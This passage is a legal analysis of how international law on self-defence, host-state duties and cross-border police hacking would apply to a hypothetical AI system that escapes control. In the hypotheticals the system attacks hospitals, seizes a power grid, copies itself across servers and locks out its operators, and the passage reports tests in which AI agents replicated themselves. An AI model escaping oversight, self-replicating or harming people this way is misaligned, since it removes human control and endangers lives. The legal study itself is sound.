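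France, Denmark and Norway relied instead on Security Council resolutions condemning ISIL. In Resolution 2249 of November 2015, the Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the group in compliance with international law, but it didn't authorise force. Syria replied the following month that states distorted the Charter by using Article 51 to justify strikes without its cooperation.

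A 2016 count by Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks, summarised by Terranova, found that ten states had explicitly endorsed the doctrine: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. It also counted Belgium, Iran and South Africa as having endorsed it implicitly. Even this small total seems too high, because Russia's position has been inconsistent. Russia used the argument in 2002 to threaten action against Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it declared that operations in Syria without the consent of the Syrian government or the approval of the Security Council were unlawful.

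The states counted as objectors included Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba, and others have since spoken out. As a Security Council member, Mexico held an informal meeting on the subject in February 2021. It warned that states were widening the exceptions to the ban on force without agreement, and said that other governments' silence should not count as consent. Brazil holds that a host state's failure to act may be wrongful, but that the remedy must be peaceful. It also fears that attribution online is so difficult that nobody could check for abuse, and that small but persistent military operations would undermine the Charter. France also does not accept a host state's failure to act as an exception to the ban.

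The critics' strongest point is that the victim state decides for itself whether the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the threat. The host hasn't attacked anyone and may dispute the evidence, yet no outside body has to check the claim before the victim uses force.

Supporters reply that the victim's right to defend itself also deserves weight. Schmitt and Watts would balance the two states' rights by allowing the victim to act, provided it first warns the host if it can and does no more than is needed to end the attack. The United States told a UN expert group in 2014 that the victim must make a reasonable, good-faith effort to get the host's consent. *Self defence and non state actors* also defends force on a host state's territory, arguing from the structure of the right of self-defence. Schmitt and Pakkam add that, without the doctrine, a victim of the gravest attacks could only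 respond to a breach of due diligence or, perhaps, plead necessity.

That is a good reason to want such a rule, but it doesn't show that states have accepted one. O'Meara concludes that state practice is too limited to make the doctrine established law, and that relying on it in cyberspace is legally risky. This seems right, given how few states have endorsed it.

### A host that can't find the system but can cut the power

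Deeks's longer article, *Unwilling or Unable* (2012), argues that states and scholars have hardly discussed what the test requires, and that this undermines its legitimacy. Terranova collects factors that scholars have since suggested, including the host state's resources, its response to earlier attacks, and whether it investigates and prosecutes the attackers. These factors suit armed groups better than AI systems, because an AI system can't stand trial and switching off a server takes few resources.

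Suppose State B has no specialists who could find the AI system among 10,000 servers. If State A knows which 40 machines are involved, it can send State B a list, and State B can order the cloud company to cut their power. A technician could do that without knowing anything about AI. State B is able to stop the attack, because a government's abilities should include what it can order companies on its territory to do. State A can't make State B "unable" by keeping the list secret, even if disclosing it would reveal how State A's intelligence services work.

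The case is harder if State A knows only that the system is somewhere in the building. State B could stop it by cutting power to the whole data centre, but all 300 customers would lose service. If State B refuses, it is unwilling rather than unable, and it may have a good reason if the customers include its own hospitals. The refusal only weakly supports a strike, which would cause the same outage and also destroy the building. State B could also switch off one section at a time and ask State A whether the attack has stopped. This might fail if the system can move between machines, but State A would have trouble calling State B unable before State B had tried it.

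State B might instead lack the legal power to act quickly. Suppose its officials need a court order before they can cut off a company's electricity, and the court takes three days. State B can't use its own laws to excuse a breach of its duty to State A. Whether it counts as unable to stop the attack should depend on how long the hospitals can cope. If they can work from paper records until the order arrives, State B can still stop the attack in time. If patients will die overnight, the order will come too late, and supporters of the doctrine would probably treat State B as unable.

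A host state seems most likely to be truly unable to act when its government has lost control of the area, or when the company's staff can't safely reach the machines. Even then, State A would first have to ask whether State B would accept help. A host that lets foreign technicians in is cooperating, even if it couldn't have done the work alone.

### The burden on the least developed countries

Terranova argues that AI would make the "unable" standard much more dangerous to poor countries. Terrorist groups are likely to obtain AI weapons cheaply, but defending against those weapons takes a lot of money and skilled staff. Many of the least developed countries still struggle to provide affordable broadband. If a group launched AI-guided drones from one of these countries, the victim state could almost always claim that the host state was unable to stop the group, and use force there.

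Terranova would therefore remove inability from the test. A state could use force only if the host refused both to deal with the threat and to accept reasonable help. If a well-equipped state suffered a drone attack from a poor country, it would have to offer its technology before sending forces. This would fit State B well, since it might need only a few technicians and a list of servers.

Terranova's proposal has a loophole, however. It would let the victim go further without approval if the victim decides that the help the host has accepted isn't enough. The victim would again be judging its own case, and a determined government could offer token help for a day and then launch the strike it had already planned.

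If inability cannot be removed, Terranova suggests requiring the victim to show that it can deal with the threat better than the host can. This requirement would be useful in State A's case. If copies of the AI system are already running in other countries, State A may be no more able to end the attack by bombing the data centre than State B is by unplugging it.

Terranova was writing about terrorists with AI weapons, not systems that nobody controls, and the burden might fall differently with data centres. Large ones are mostly in richer countries, so the poorest states are less likely to host a dangerous system. Power also matters, because few governments would dare to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, whatever those countries had failed to do. In practice, the doctrine would therefore apply mainly to states that can't retaliate.

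### Force as a last resort

Self-defence is lawful only if it is necessary and proportionate. O'Meara explains necessity to mean that force must be the last resort. State A doesn't have to try every alternative in turn, but it may use force only if peaceful measures are unavailable or unlikely to stop the attack by themselves. Peaceful measures include diplomacy, police cooperation, countermeasures and ordinary network defences such as firewalls and software patches. If repairing the flaw that let the AI system into the hospital networks would end the attack, State A may not use force.

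State A must also consider milder operations against the servers. If its hackers can pause the program or delete its files, they can probably stop the attack without using force in the legal sense, and a missile strike would be unnecessary. The states best equipped for a precise strike abroad also tend to have the most capable hackers, so they would often struggle to show that only a strike would work.

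State B can also remove the need for force by acting itself. O'Meara considers force unnecessary if the host state is dealing effectively with the attackers, alone or together with the victim state. If State B's police are cutting the power while State A's aircraft are on their way, the aircraft have to turn back.

Necessity also limits what State A may target. O'Meara would confine defensive force to the source of the attack and to military targets connected with it. State A could argue that the 40 servers have become such a target, but the other 9,960 have not. Necessity would probably also rule out releasing a self-copying program that seeks out every copy of the AI system, because its operators couldn't aim it and it could spread to computers that have nothing to do with the attack.

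A strike is easiest to defend if the AI system has locked out every remote operator, State B has refused to cut the power or accept help, and the hospitals can't protect themselves. Even then, State A would have to persuade other governments that the system, or someone behind it, had carried out an armed attack. It would also need them to accept the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. How soon State A may act if the system hasn't attacked yet is a separate dispute.

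### Reporting to the Security Council

A state that uses force in self-defence doesn't need the Security Council's permission, but Article 51 requires it to report the action to the Council immediately. Its right to continue lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that the absence of a report may suggest the state didn't believe it was defending itself.

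State A's letter should describe the harm to its hospitals, the evidence that the harm came from the 40 servers, its requests to State B and why nothing milder would have worked. Terranova would also have the letter explain why State A was better able than State B to stop the attack. State A should say whether it is claiming self-defence against people or against the AI system itself, since other states can't accept or reject a new reading of Article 51 that the letter doesn't state.

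The duty to report to the Security Council doesn't apply if State A only deletes the system's files and pleads necessity. A government that wants to keep such an operation secret may also prefer that plea for this reason. But if State A later claims that the deletion was self-defence, State B can ask why State A never reported it.

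## How close must an armed attack be before a state may use force?

The AI system in the hypothetical case is already disrupting hospitals. If that harm is grave enough to be an armed attack, State A would not be acting too early by using force. Timing becomes a problem when a government discovers such a system before it has hurt anyone, because Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and none has occurred yet.

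The international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions, which Middle East Eye summarised after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The strictest allows force only after an attack has occurred. The second also allows it against an imminent attack. The third would allow preventive force against threats that might materialise later, particularly threats to a state's existence. Most international lawyers consider the third position untenable, and France expressly rejects preventive self-defence.

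The choice between the first two positions is less settled. Schmitt and Pakkam find that governments with published views on cyber operations generally accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They treat the African Union, which calls the question "controversial" and leans towards the strict reading, as an outlier. But the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, nearly two thirds of the world's states, declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The second position is therefore common among Western governments but may be a minority view worldwide.

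### The Caroline incident

The classic formula for imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were occupying an island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and the *Caroline* was supplying them from the New York shore. On the night of 29 December, British forces crossed the river, seized the boat at its American mooring, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died.

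The American secretary of state, John Forsyth, demanded an explanation a week later, according to *The case of Alexander McLeod*, a study of the affair. In an 1841 text preserved by Georgia Historic Newspapers, Britain answered that it had defended its territory against "British rebels and American pirates" who had armed themselves in the United States. By then New York was prosecuting McLeod, a Canadian, for murder over the raid.

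Forsyth's successor, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British envoy in April 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used must not be unreasonable or excessive. In 1842, Lord Ashburton accepted this standard on Britain's behalf but argued that the raid had met it.

The Caroline incident is an odd precedent for acting before an attack, because the rebels had already invaded British territory. States were also still free to go to war in 1837, so Webster was not interpreting a ban on force like the one in the UN Charter. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) considers it debatable whether customary law allows anticipatory self-defence at all. If it does, he would require the attack to be unavoidable and so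 close that the victim has no time to try anything else.

### The last window of opportunity

Rule 73 of the Tallinn Manual allows self-defence if a cyber armed attack "occurs or is imminent". Most of the experts thought Webster's formula would usually be unworkable online, where a victim can rarely predict when an attack will start and the damage may follow within seconds. They preferred the "last window of opportunity" test. Under this test, a state may act even weeks before an armed attack if the attacker is clearly committed to it and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively if it waits.

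In 2017, Australia's attorney general defended the test with the example of a cyberattack that could kill many people and could be launched "in a split-second". He asked whether a state really had no right to act before then. The example is a good reason not to wait for the launch, but it doesn't explain how the state would know that a launch was coming.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser approach in 2012 for attacks by armed groups. His eighth principle, quoted in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), lists five factors:

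- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the harm
- whether the state will have later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to others

A state doesn't need to know where an attack will happen or what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for believing that one is imminent. Because imminence is judged by weighing factors, none of which is strictly required, a government could argue that a catastrophic attack was imminent even if it was fairly unlikely.

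Both approaches leave the first judgment to the state that wants to use force. Kevin Jon Heller, in Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), shows how loosely that judgment can be made. In 2022, Schmitt divided the test into three elements: the capability to attack, a decision to attack, and the need to act now. He rejected Russia's claim of self-defence against Ukraine because Ukraine had not decided to attack. In 2025, writing about Israel's strikes on Iran, he was willing to count a nuclear capability that Iran would probably acquire in the near term. Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition has to be. He expects states to make honest mistakes about other states' intentions and, more often, to find pretexts for aggression.

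A few days before Heller's post, Nicholas Tsagourias, who wrote the Articles of War analysis, argued that governments often can't publish their intelligence, and that others shouldn't dismiss a claim just because the evidence is secret. That is fair to a government acting in good faith, but without seeing the evidence, nobody else can tell which governments are acting in good faith.

Heller counts at most four states in favour of the last-window test (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Israel) and 120 against it. The figure of 120 needs some caution because the Non-Aligned statements he quotes condemn "pre-emptive attack" and any rewriting of Article 51 but don't mention this test by name. Still, they make it very hard to argue that other states have quietly accepted it.

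### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq that Israel believed would produce material for weapons. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted international inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty.

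The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* quotes the US explanation that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify defensive force. There was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack.

Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria drew little public protest. In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025), Terry Gill attributes the lack of protest partly to secrecy on both sides, since Syria had never reported the facility. He argues that silence doesn't show that states believe such strikes are lawful, and he sees no new right to destroy weapons programmes by force.

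### The strikes on Iran

Israel struck Iran's nuclear and missile facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025. It told the Security Council that this was its last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month, saying it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel.

Tsagourias considers the Israeli operation lawful. He cites Iranian leaders' threats to destroy Israel, earlier attacks by Iran and the armed groups it supported, and a statement by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran was months, not years, from having a nuclear weapon. In his view, a state that must wait for a nuclear strike has no meaningful right of self-defence. Gill answers that there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and that negotiations were still going on. He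 considers the strikes much closer to preventive war.

Governments were unevenly divided over Israel's attack. The Non-Aligned Movement condemned it "in the strongest terms", as Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025) records. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also condemned it, while several Western governments were more restrained, according to Just Security. Their restraint is weak evidence that they thought the attack was legal, because Israel is their ally.

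The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) argues that the three countries had been in an armed conflict since at least June 2025, so the United States didn't need a new justification for using force. The paper "does not rely on a theory of imminence", though in a footnote it still defends striking a hostile state before it obtains a nuclear weapon, on the grounds that this is the last effective opportunity to act.

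Just Security objects that this confuses two bodies of law. The existence of an armed conflict means that the laws of war apply, but it doesn't establish who was entitled to start it. The memorandum also identifies no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025. The State Department's choice suggests that even a government that favours a broad idea of imminence may doubt that the idea will persuade others.

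### A power grid under an AI system's control

These tests are harder to apply to fast attacks. An army has to move troops and supplies before it invades, so a government can use how close an invasion appears to be as evidence of whether it will happen. An AI system that already controls a power grid may be minutes away from causing deaths and stay that way for months, so its closeness is weaker evidence that an attack will happen.

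Suppose the AI system in State B takes control of State A's grid at hour 0. It doesn't switch anything off yet, but it could cause deadly outages within minutes at any time. State A notices immediately and warns State B, which agrees to shut the system down but needs 48 hours. At hour 20, the system starts disabling safety equipment and locking out the grid's operators. At hour 30, it cuts the power and people begin to die. State B shuts the system down at hour 48.

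The table is based on three assumptions: an AI system acting alone can carry out an armed attack (which is doubtful under existing law), State A may use force in State B at all, and State A has no milder way to protect itself.

| Time | Attack must have occurred | *Caroline* formula | Last window of opportunity | Bethlehem's factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hour 0, system in training | No force | No force | No force | Very probably no force |
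| Hour 0, system controls the grid | Probably no force | Probably no force | Depends on evidence of commitment | Arguable |
| Hour 20, system prepares an outage | Disputed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Hour 30, people are dying | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| After hour 48, system is off | No force | No force | No force | No force |

At hour 0, State A could argue that the attack has already begun. Roscini notes that the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein uses the term "interceptive" self-defence for a response to an attack that has started but not yet had its effects. A missile in flight fits that description, but it will land unless someone stops it, whereas the AI system might control the grid indefinitely without disrupting it.

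The *Caroline* formula is hard to apply here because the harm would come very soon if it came at all. Under Roscini's reading, which requires the attack to be unavoidable, State A would have to wait for better evidence.

Under the last-window test, two of Schmitt's three elements are met because the system is capable of the attack and any minute could be State A's last chance to prevent it. The result therefore depends on the third, whether the system is committed to attacking. Investigators might learn this from its instructions or logs, or from what it did to other grids. Without such evidence, State A would be treating the ability to attack as a decision to attack, which the United States refused to accept in 1981.

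Bethlehem's factors support State A most strongly at hour 0. The possible harm is grave and immediate, and if the same system has already attacked hospitals, State A can point to a pattern. State B's promised shutdown counts against a strike because the shutdown would do less damage. How much it counts depends on how likely the system is to act in the next 48 hours, which State A may not know.

State A must also show at every stage that force is necessary. If it can disconnect the grid's controls from outside networks and run the substations by hand, it can wait for State B, and a strike would be unlawful under all of the tests. A strike might also fail, because the system may have left instructions inside State A's grid computers.

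At hour 30, a strike could prevent up to 18 hours of outages. By hour 47 it could prevent only one, and State A would struggle to justify bombing a building that State B was about to switch off. After hour 48, a strike would be a reprisal unless more attacks were coming. Roscini says it is generally accepted that a state may use force to prevent the next attack in a continuing campaign, so State A's position would differ if another copy in State B were about to take over.

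### A system that is still in training

Suppose State A learns that a company in State B is training an AI system that could one day seize power grids. The system has attacked nobody, and neither the company nor State B wants it to. State A has a weaker case for force than Israel had at Osirak, where Israel at least said that a hostile government intended to use nuclear weapons against it.

State A might adapt Schmitt's argument about Iran. He was willing to relax the capability requirement partly because Iran could quickly move a finished weapon underground, out of reach. A trained AI system could similarly copy itself to a dozen countries, so the last good opportunity to stop it might come before training ends.

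The parallel covers only the third element, the need to act now. Nobody has decided to attack, and any claim that the finished system would do so is a prediction about software that doesn't exist yet. Striking the data centre would be preventive force of the kind that most states reject, and a policy of threatening sabotage to deter rival AI projects wouldn't change that. If State B had trained the system for use against State A and ordered its launch, State A would have a much better claim, but it would then be defending itself against State B.

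### Relying on an AI system's forecast

A government might use its own AI system to estimate how likely an attack is. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard go further and propose letting advanced AI systems authorise force against grave threats that are not imminent. The AI's role in their proposal is to forecast the threat, which could come from any source. They accept that the law doesn't generally allow such force today.

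The main difficulty for Grimal and Pollard is the rule that force must be a last resort. If a system predicts in 2021 that an attack will come in 2029, the victim has eight years to try something else. They would judge necessity as of 2029, on the theory that the system has already calculated every move in between, much as a chess engine does. The system would also have to consider the aftermath of a war, and could act early if doing so was likely to cause less harm.

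Roscini replies that this mistakes probability for certainty, since international politics has countless variables, unlike chess, which has two players and a limited set of moves. Even if an attack in eight years were certain, the state would still have to show that nothing peaceful could prevent it, which is harder when there is more time. This last objection seems decisive, because the proposal works only if the forecast already accounts for everything diplomacy might achieve.

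Roscini sees a use for AI in detecting threats and comparing possible responses. But few armed attacks have occurred since 1945, and their circumstances were very different, so a forecasting system has little data to learn from. An enemy could also deceive it with poisoned data or fake network traffic, and officials under time pressure may approve whatever it recommends. He thinks a reported 90 percent likelihood of attack would not be enough unless the system also explained its grounds.

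If State A's own AI system reports at hour 0 that the AI system in the grid will probably attack, State A needs to know whether that report is based on instructions found in the code or on a resemblance to earlier incidents.

### Honest mistakes

State A may be wrong. The supposed takeover could be a sensor fault, or the traffic from State B could be a decoy. Neither the UN Charter nor the ILC Articles specify whether a state that honestly but mistakenly uses force in self-defence has broken the law.

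On a strict reading, a state that uses force in the mistaken belief that it faces an armed attack has broken the law, because Article 51 requires an armed attack and there wasn't one. The International Court of Justice gave this reading some support in *Oil Platforms*, where it called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left states no "measure of discretion". The Tallinn experts were more lenient and would ask whether the state's conclusion was reasonable given the information it had at the time.

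In the best-known case, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. The United States later paid compensation to the victims' families without admitting liability.

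Milanovic has tentatively accepted a defence of honest and reasonable mistake for on-the-spot reactions, when a state has no time to deliberate. Extending the defence much further would be strange, because a state that takes countermeasures, such as deleting files, acts at its own risk if it turns out to be wrong, and a state that uses armed force should hardly be treated more leniently.

Unlike a ship's captain with a few minutes to decide, State A has spent two days planning a strike while State B works on a shutdown. It has had time to check its sensors, ask State B what it has found and have people examine any AI forecast. If it skipped those steps and bombed the wrong building, its mistake would be hard to call reasonable.

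## What if the location of the servers is unknown?

So far State A has known that the 40 servers are in State B. But it might be able to reach them over a network, and even log in, without knowing which country they are in. Lawyers who work on cybercrime call this "loss of location". It is a problem because State A doesn't know which state to ask, warn or accuse.

### How investigators lose track of a server

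An anonymising network such as Tor passes traffic through a chain of computers, each of which has only its neighbours' addresses. If a server is reached through such a network, State A's operators could exchange data with it without seeing its real address. Attackers can get a similar result by renting ordinary servers under false names and using them as relays. The hospitals' logs would then show a relay's address in one country while the AI system ran in another.

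Cloud providers may move a customer's data between data centres, split it up or keep copies in several countries. The customer often doesn't know where the data is, but the provider can usually find out.

If an AI system copies itself, even a correct location may be out of date within hours. In controlled tests since late 2024, AI agents have launched working copies of themselves without human help, and AI systems have become far more capable over that period.

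State A has one advantage over police looking for a hidden website. A large AI model needs powerful chips, and relatively few companies rent out 40 servers full of them. State A could ask those companies to check their customers before it hacks into any computers.

### Police powers when the country is unknown

Most of the law on this subject concerns criminal evidence. The Council of Europe's *Transborder access and jurisdiction* (2012) reports a survey of 18 countries. In one scenario, police searching a suspect's home find a computer switched on and obtain the password to data stored elsewhere. Most of the countries let police open the data if they couldn't tell where it was. If the data was clearly abroad, seven allowed this and ten did not. Most countries ruled out or tightly limited breaking into a computer with special software even when its location was unknown, and almost none allowed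 it when the computer was clearly abroad.

Police in some countries therefore had more power when they did not know where the servers were. This gives investigators a reason not to look very hard, so a rule that excuses them for not knowing the location should also require a real effort to find it.

The Dutch Computer Crime Act III, one of the broadest such laws, lets investigators secretly enter a suspect's phone, computer or server. According to Law & More's *Computer Crime III Act*, the power took effect on 1 March 2019, covers only serious offences and requires prior written authorisation from an investigating judge. The government's explanatory memorandum, the *Memorie van toelichting*, lists several purposes, including locating a computer, recording its data and making data inaccessible. For the last two, the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least eight years or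 appear on a government list.

If Dutch investigators can't reasonably find out where the computer is, they may go ahead without a foreign state's consent. Once they learn it is abroad, they should in principle ask that state for legal assistance. The College van procureurs-generaal's *Aanwijzing advisering door de Centrale toetsingscommissie* (2026) still lists the prosecution service's separate guideline on these international questions as relevant policy.

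In the United States, a judge could generally authorise a search only within the judge's own district, which made it hard to get a warrant for a computer whose location was unknown. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let judges authorise investigators to search computers remotely and "seize or copy" data outside the judges' districts if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. Judges can also do this in investigations of hacked computers spread across five or more districts.

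The US Justice Department, which proposed the change to Rule 41, accepted that such a warrant has no legal effect abroad. But if the computer turns out to be in another country, the rule doesn't require investigators to tell that country's government. They only have to make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose computer they searched or whose data they took.

Belgium adopted a more cautious rule in 2000, which a Belgian prosecutor and an investigating judge described for the Council of Europe. An investigating judge could extend a computer search to a system elsewhere if this was necessary to find the truth and either other measures would be disproportionate or evidence might disappear. If the data seemed to be outside Belgium, police could only copy it. The justice ministry then had to inform the other state if it could reasonably identify that state, but it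 rarely could.

Portugal lets its authorities extend a search no matter where the data is, according to Verdelho (2019). National laws like this show what some governments are willing to authorise, but they can't make a search lawful under international law.

### Does sovereignty depend on what the acting state knew?

On the strict view, State A breaches the sovereignty of whichever state hosts the servers, even if State A could not have known which state that was. This fits the general rule that a breach usually doesn't depend on the acting state's intentions. A military pilot who misreads a map and crosses a border has still entered foreign airspace. State A has less of an excuse than the pilot, because it knows that the servers are probably abroad and enters them anyway.

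Others would tolerate good-faith access until investigators establish the location. Kerr and Murphy defend a version of this view in *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web* (2017). They argue that the ban on foreign police work is based on the assumption that police can ask for consent first, which is impossible when someone hides behind Tor. If the ban still applied, they argue, no government could lawfully search for a hidden criminal, even if every government wanted the criminal found. They also cite the Tallinn Manual, whose experts found that international law doesn't clearly address the situation.

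Kerr and Murphy's main evidence is how governments have reacted. In the Playpen investigation, the FBI sent code to visitors of a hidden child abuse website with over 100,000 user accounts. The code searched more than 1,000 computers in many countries, and they knew of no government that had objected. Australian authorities hacked visitors to a similar site, including some in the United States, and American prosecutors used the results to bring charges.

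Kerr and Murphy conclude that states accept hacking if it is necessary to find out whose consent the investigators need. This would help State A locate the 40 servers, but it wouldn't entitle State A to delete anything on them.

### Ghappour's warning

Kerr and Murphy were replying to Ghappour's *Searching Places Unknown* (2017), which called police hacking on the dark web a "looming flashpoint between criminal procedure and international law". If police hack computers without knowing their location, some will inevitably be abroad. Ghappour warned that hacking them could offend foreign governments, violate their sovereignty and expose American investigators to prosecution. He was particularly worried that ordinary agents, who may not understand the diplomatic risks, could decide to use hacking tools without enough supervision from senior officials.

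One of Ghappour's examples is from 2002, when Russia charged FBI agents who had used a suspect's username and password to log into his account on a Russian server. Kerr and Murphy object that this case involved neither the dark web nor the hacking tools in question, and that Ghappour gives no example of friction over either. Yamaguchi also reports that there seem to be no known protests against remote police searches conducted without the host state's consent, although the Russian charges look like such a protest.

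Kerr and Murphy have the better evidence on child abuse websites. But they attribute much of the cooperation to countries' similar laws and priorities for these crimes. They expect more opposition when the conduct isn't a crime everywhere. Attacking hospitals is a crime almost everywhere, which helps State A. However, a government that finds a foreign military's code on a server in its territory may have only State A's word that the target was a dangerous AI system. Ghappour's warning therefore applies more strongly to State A than to the investigations he wrote about.

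His concern about supervision also applies. FBI testimony suggests that several levels of management discussed the Playpen operation beforehand. State A's foreign ministry should take part in a similar discussion, since it will have to deal with whichever government turns out to be hosting the servers.

### The power of disposal

The Council of Europe's 2012 report also considered replacing location with the "power of disposal" over the data. Someone has this power if they can alter, delete or suppress the data, or make it unusable, and have the right to exclude others from it. Under such a rule, police who didn't know where the data was could still search it if the person with this power was in their country or was one of its nationals. The report noted that the rule would need safeguards, and that some people wanted to limit it to cases in which police had lawfully obtained the login details.

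This works reasonably well for a suspect's email. A Belgian suspect's messages may be spread over servers in four countries, but the suspect can delete them all from a phone in Brussels, so Belgium has an obvious connection to the messages.

It works much less well for an AI system that nobody controls. The company that built the system has the best legal claim to its files, but it can't alter or delete the escaped copy. Whoever rented the servers may have given a false name. The AI system may be the only thing that can change the files and keep others out, but it is not a person and has no nationality. If the company's legal claim were enough, the power to act would go to State C, the developer's state, not to State A, whose hospitals are under attack.

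Power over the files also doesn't extend to the machines that store them. Even if State C could delete the AI system on this basis, it could not ruin the firmware of a cloud company's servers.

### Why states haven't agreed on a rule

The Council of Europe's 2012 report also suggested allowing access in good faith or in urgent situations, for example to prevent physical harm, as long as the police notified the other state. In June 2013 the Council's cybercrime committee decided to start work on a protocol. It put the work on hold that December, partly out of concern that reports of mass surveillance by intelligence agencies would harm the negotiations.

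The Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data and jurisdiction* (2014) describes further opposition. A committee of the European Parliament warned of "unfettered remote access" to computers in other countries. European data protection authorities argued that the law of the state where police access the data should apply, but police can't follow that state's law if they don't know which state it is. Meanwhile, more governments were adopting their own rules for data in foreign or unknown places.

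The Council of Europe (2016) again recognised a need for new solutions, partly because of uncertainty about jurisdiction. Verdelho still expected that the negotiations on a second protocol to the Budapest Convention would address loss of location, but the finished protocol has no general rule for servers in unknown countries. *Cross-Border Evidence Gathering in Criminal Crypto Investigations*, a Dutch case study, calls the continuing reliance on territory a "legal deadlock".

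### Copying data or disabling a system

Even a generous rule on collecting evidence would give State A only limited support for disabling a server. If police copy a file from the wrong country, the original is still there, and they can apologise and hand over or destroy their copy, but if State A disables the wrong server, its owner loses a working machine. State A may also not know who else uses the server. One that looks abandoned might belong to a hospital whose network the AI system has taken over.

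Belgium's copy-only rule reflects this difference. Rule 41 also refers to seizing or copying data, but the FBI has used such warrants to remove malware. When it acted against the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers, it filtered its targets by country. Dutch law goes further by letting investigators make data inaccessible. Yamaguchi notes that Japan's 2025 police law covers neutralising a device if there is no reasonable ground to believe it is in Japan. Police therefore don't have to establish which country it is in.

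The closest precedent is the Descartes case, an earlier Dutch investigation into child abuse websites. Police entered servers hidden by Tor that they knew were outside the Netherlands, probably in the United States. With a judge's approval, they copied the illegal material, destroyed the data on the servers and blocked access to it. Visitors then saw a notice from the Dutch police.

This operation resembles what State A wants to do, because the police destroyed data without being sure where it was. But they had a probable host in mind, worked closely with the American authorities and shared the evidence with them. The Council of Europe's report still listed a possible breach of sovereignty among the operation's risks. State A couldn't cooperate this way with a government it can't identify.

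### Which justifications remain

State A can't ask an unknown host for consent. A group of states could agree in advance that members may pause a dangerous AI system when they can't locate its servers, but the agreement would protect State A only if the servers turned out to be in a member state.

State A also can't send a specific warning, so it would struggle to show the breach of due diligence it needs for countermeasures. It could send a technical description of the system to every government's computer emergency team. A host state that ignored a clear and usable description might then be at fault, but State A would still have to identify that state before taking countermeasures against it.

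Self-defence is even less useful. State A can't bomb the servers without knowing where they are, and until it knows which state hosts them, it can't judge whether that state is unwilling or unable to act. A remote operation destructive enough to count as force would face the same objection.

That leaves necessity, which doesn't depend on the host's fault. In the view of Germany and the Netherlands, it doesn't depend on knowing exactly where the harm comes from either. State A can also argue that the host's help wasn't available because State A didn't know which state to ask.

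But not knowing the location also makes the plea harder to prove. Finding the host might have led to a peaceful solution, so State A would have to show that it tried to find the servers, unless there was clearly no time. State A also can't tell whether its operation will seriously impair an essential interest of the host. If it does, the plea probably fails, even if State A had no way of knowing. For both reasons, State A should do no more than pause the program and encrypt its files until it knows where the servers are.

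### Forty servers in unknown countries

Suppose the 40 servers are hidden behind an anonymising network. State A has asked the likely cloud companies for help without success, and its hospitals are turning away emergency patients. State A's operators have found a way into all 40 machines. They first run a small program that only reports each server's network address.

The results show 22 servers in State D, an ally, and 11 in State E, a nuclear-armed rival. The other seven can't be located. Under the African Union's view, State A has already breached the sovereignty of every state involved, including its ally. Under Canada's view, it probably hasn't, because the effects were negligible.

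State A can now call State D. If State D agrees, State A may delete the files on those 22 servers, and State D can waive any complaint about the earlier access. State D might prefer to have its own police switch the servers off.

State A owes State E the same respect for its sovereignty whether or not State E has nuclear weapons. Now that State A knows where the 11 servers are, it can no longer argue that it has no state to ask. It has to warn State E and give it a chance to act, unless the hospitals can't wait even that long. It should also disclose that its operators have already been inside the servers, since State E may find the code before it is told. If State E could easily stop the system but refuses, State A may be able to take countermeasures.

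State A can still plead necessity for the seven servers it can't locate, but only if stopping them would protect the hospitals. It may pause the program on those servers while it keeps trying to locate them.

If patients were dying and State A had to pause all 40 programs before locating any of them, learning afterwards that 11 were in State E wouldn't by itself defeat its plea of necessity. State A wouldn't have to let the attack on its hospitals resume, but it should give State E the decryption key, explain what it did and remove its own access once State E takes over.

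State A also has to treat the addresses with some caution, because an address may belong to a relay rather than to the server behind it. If one of the 22 servers that seemed to be in State D is really in State E, State D's permission doesn't cover it.

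## How much harm to other users of a shared data centre is lawful?

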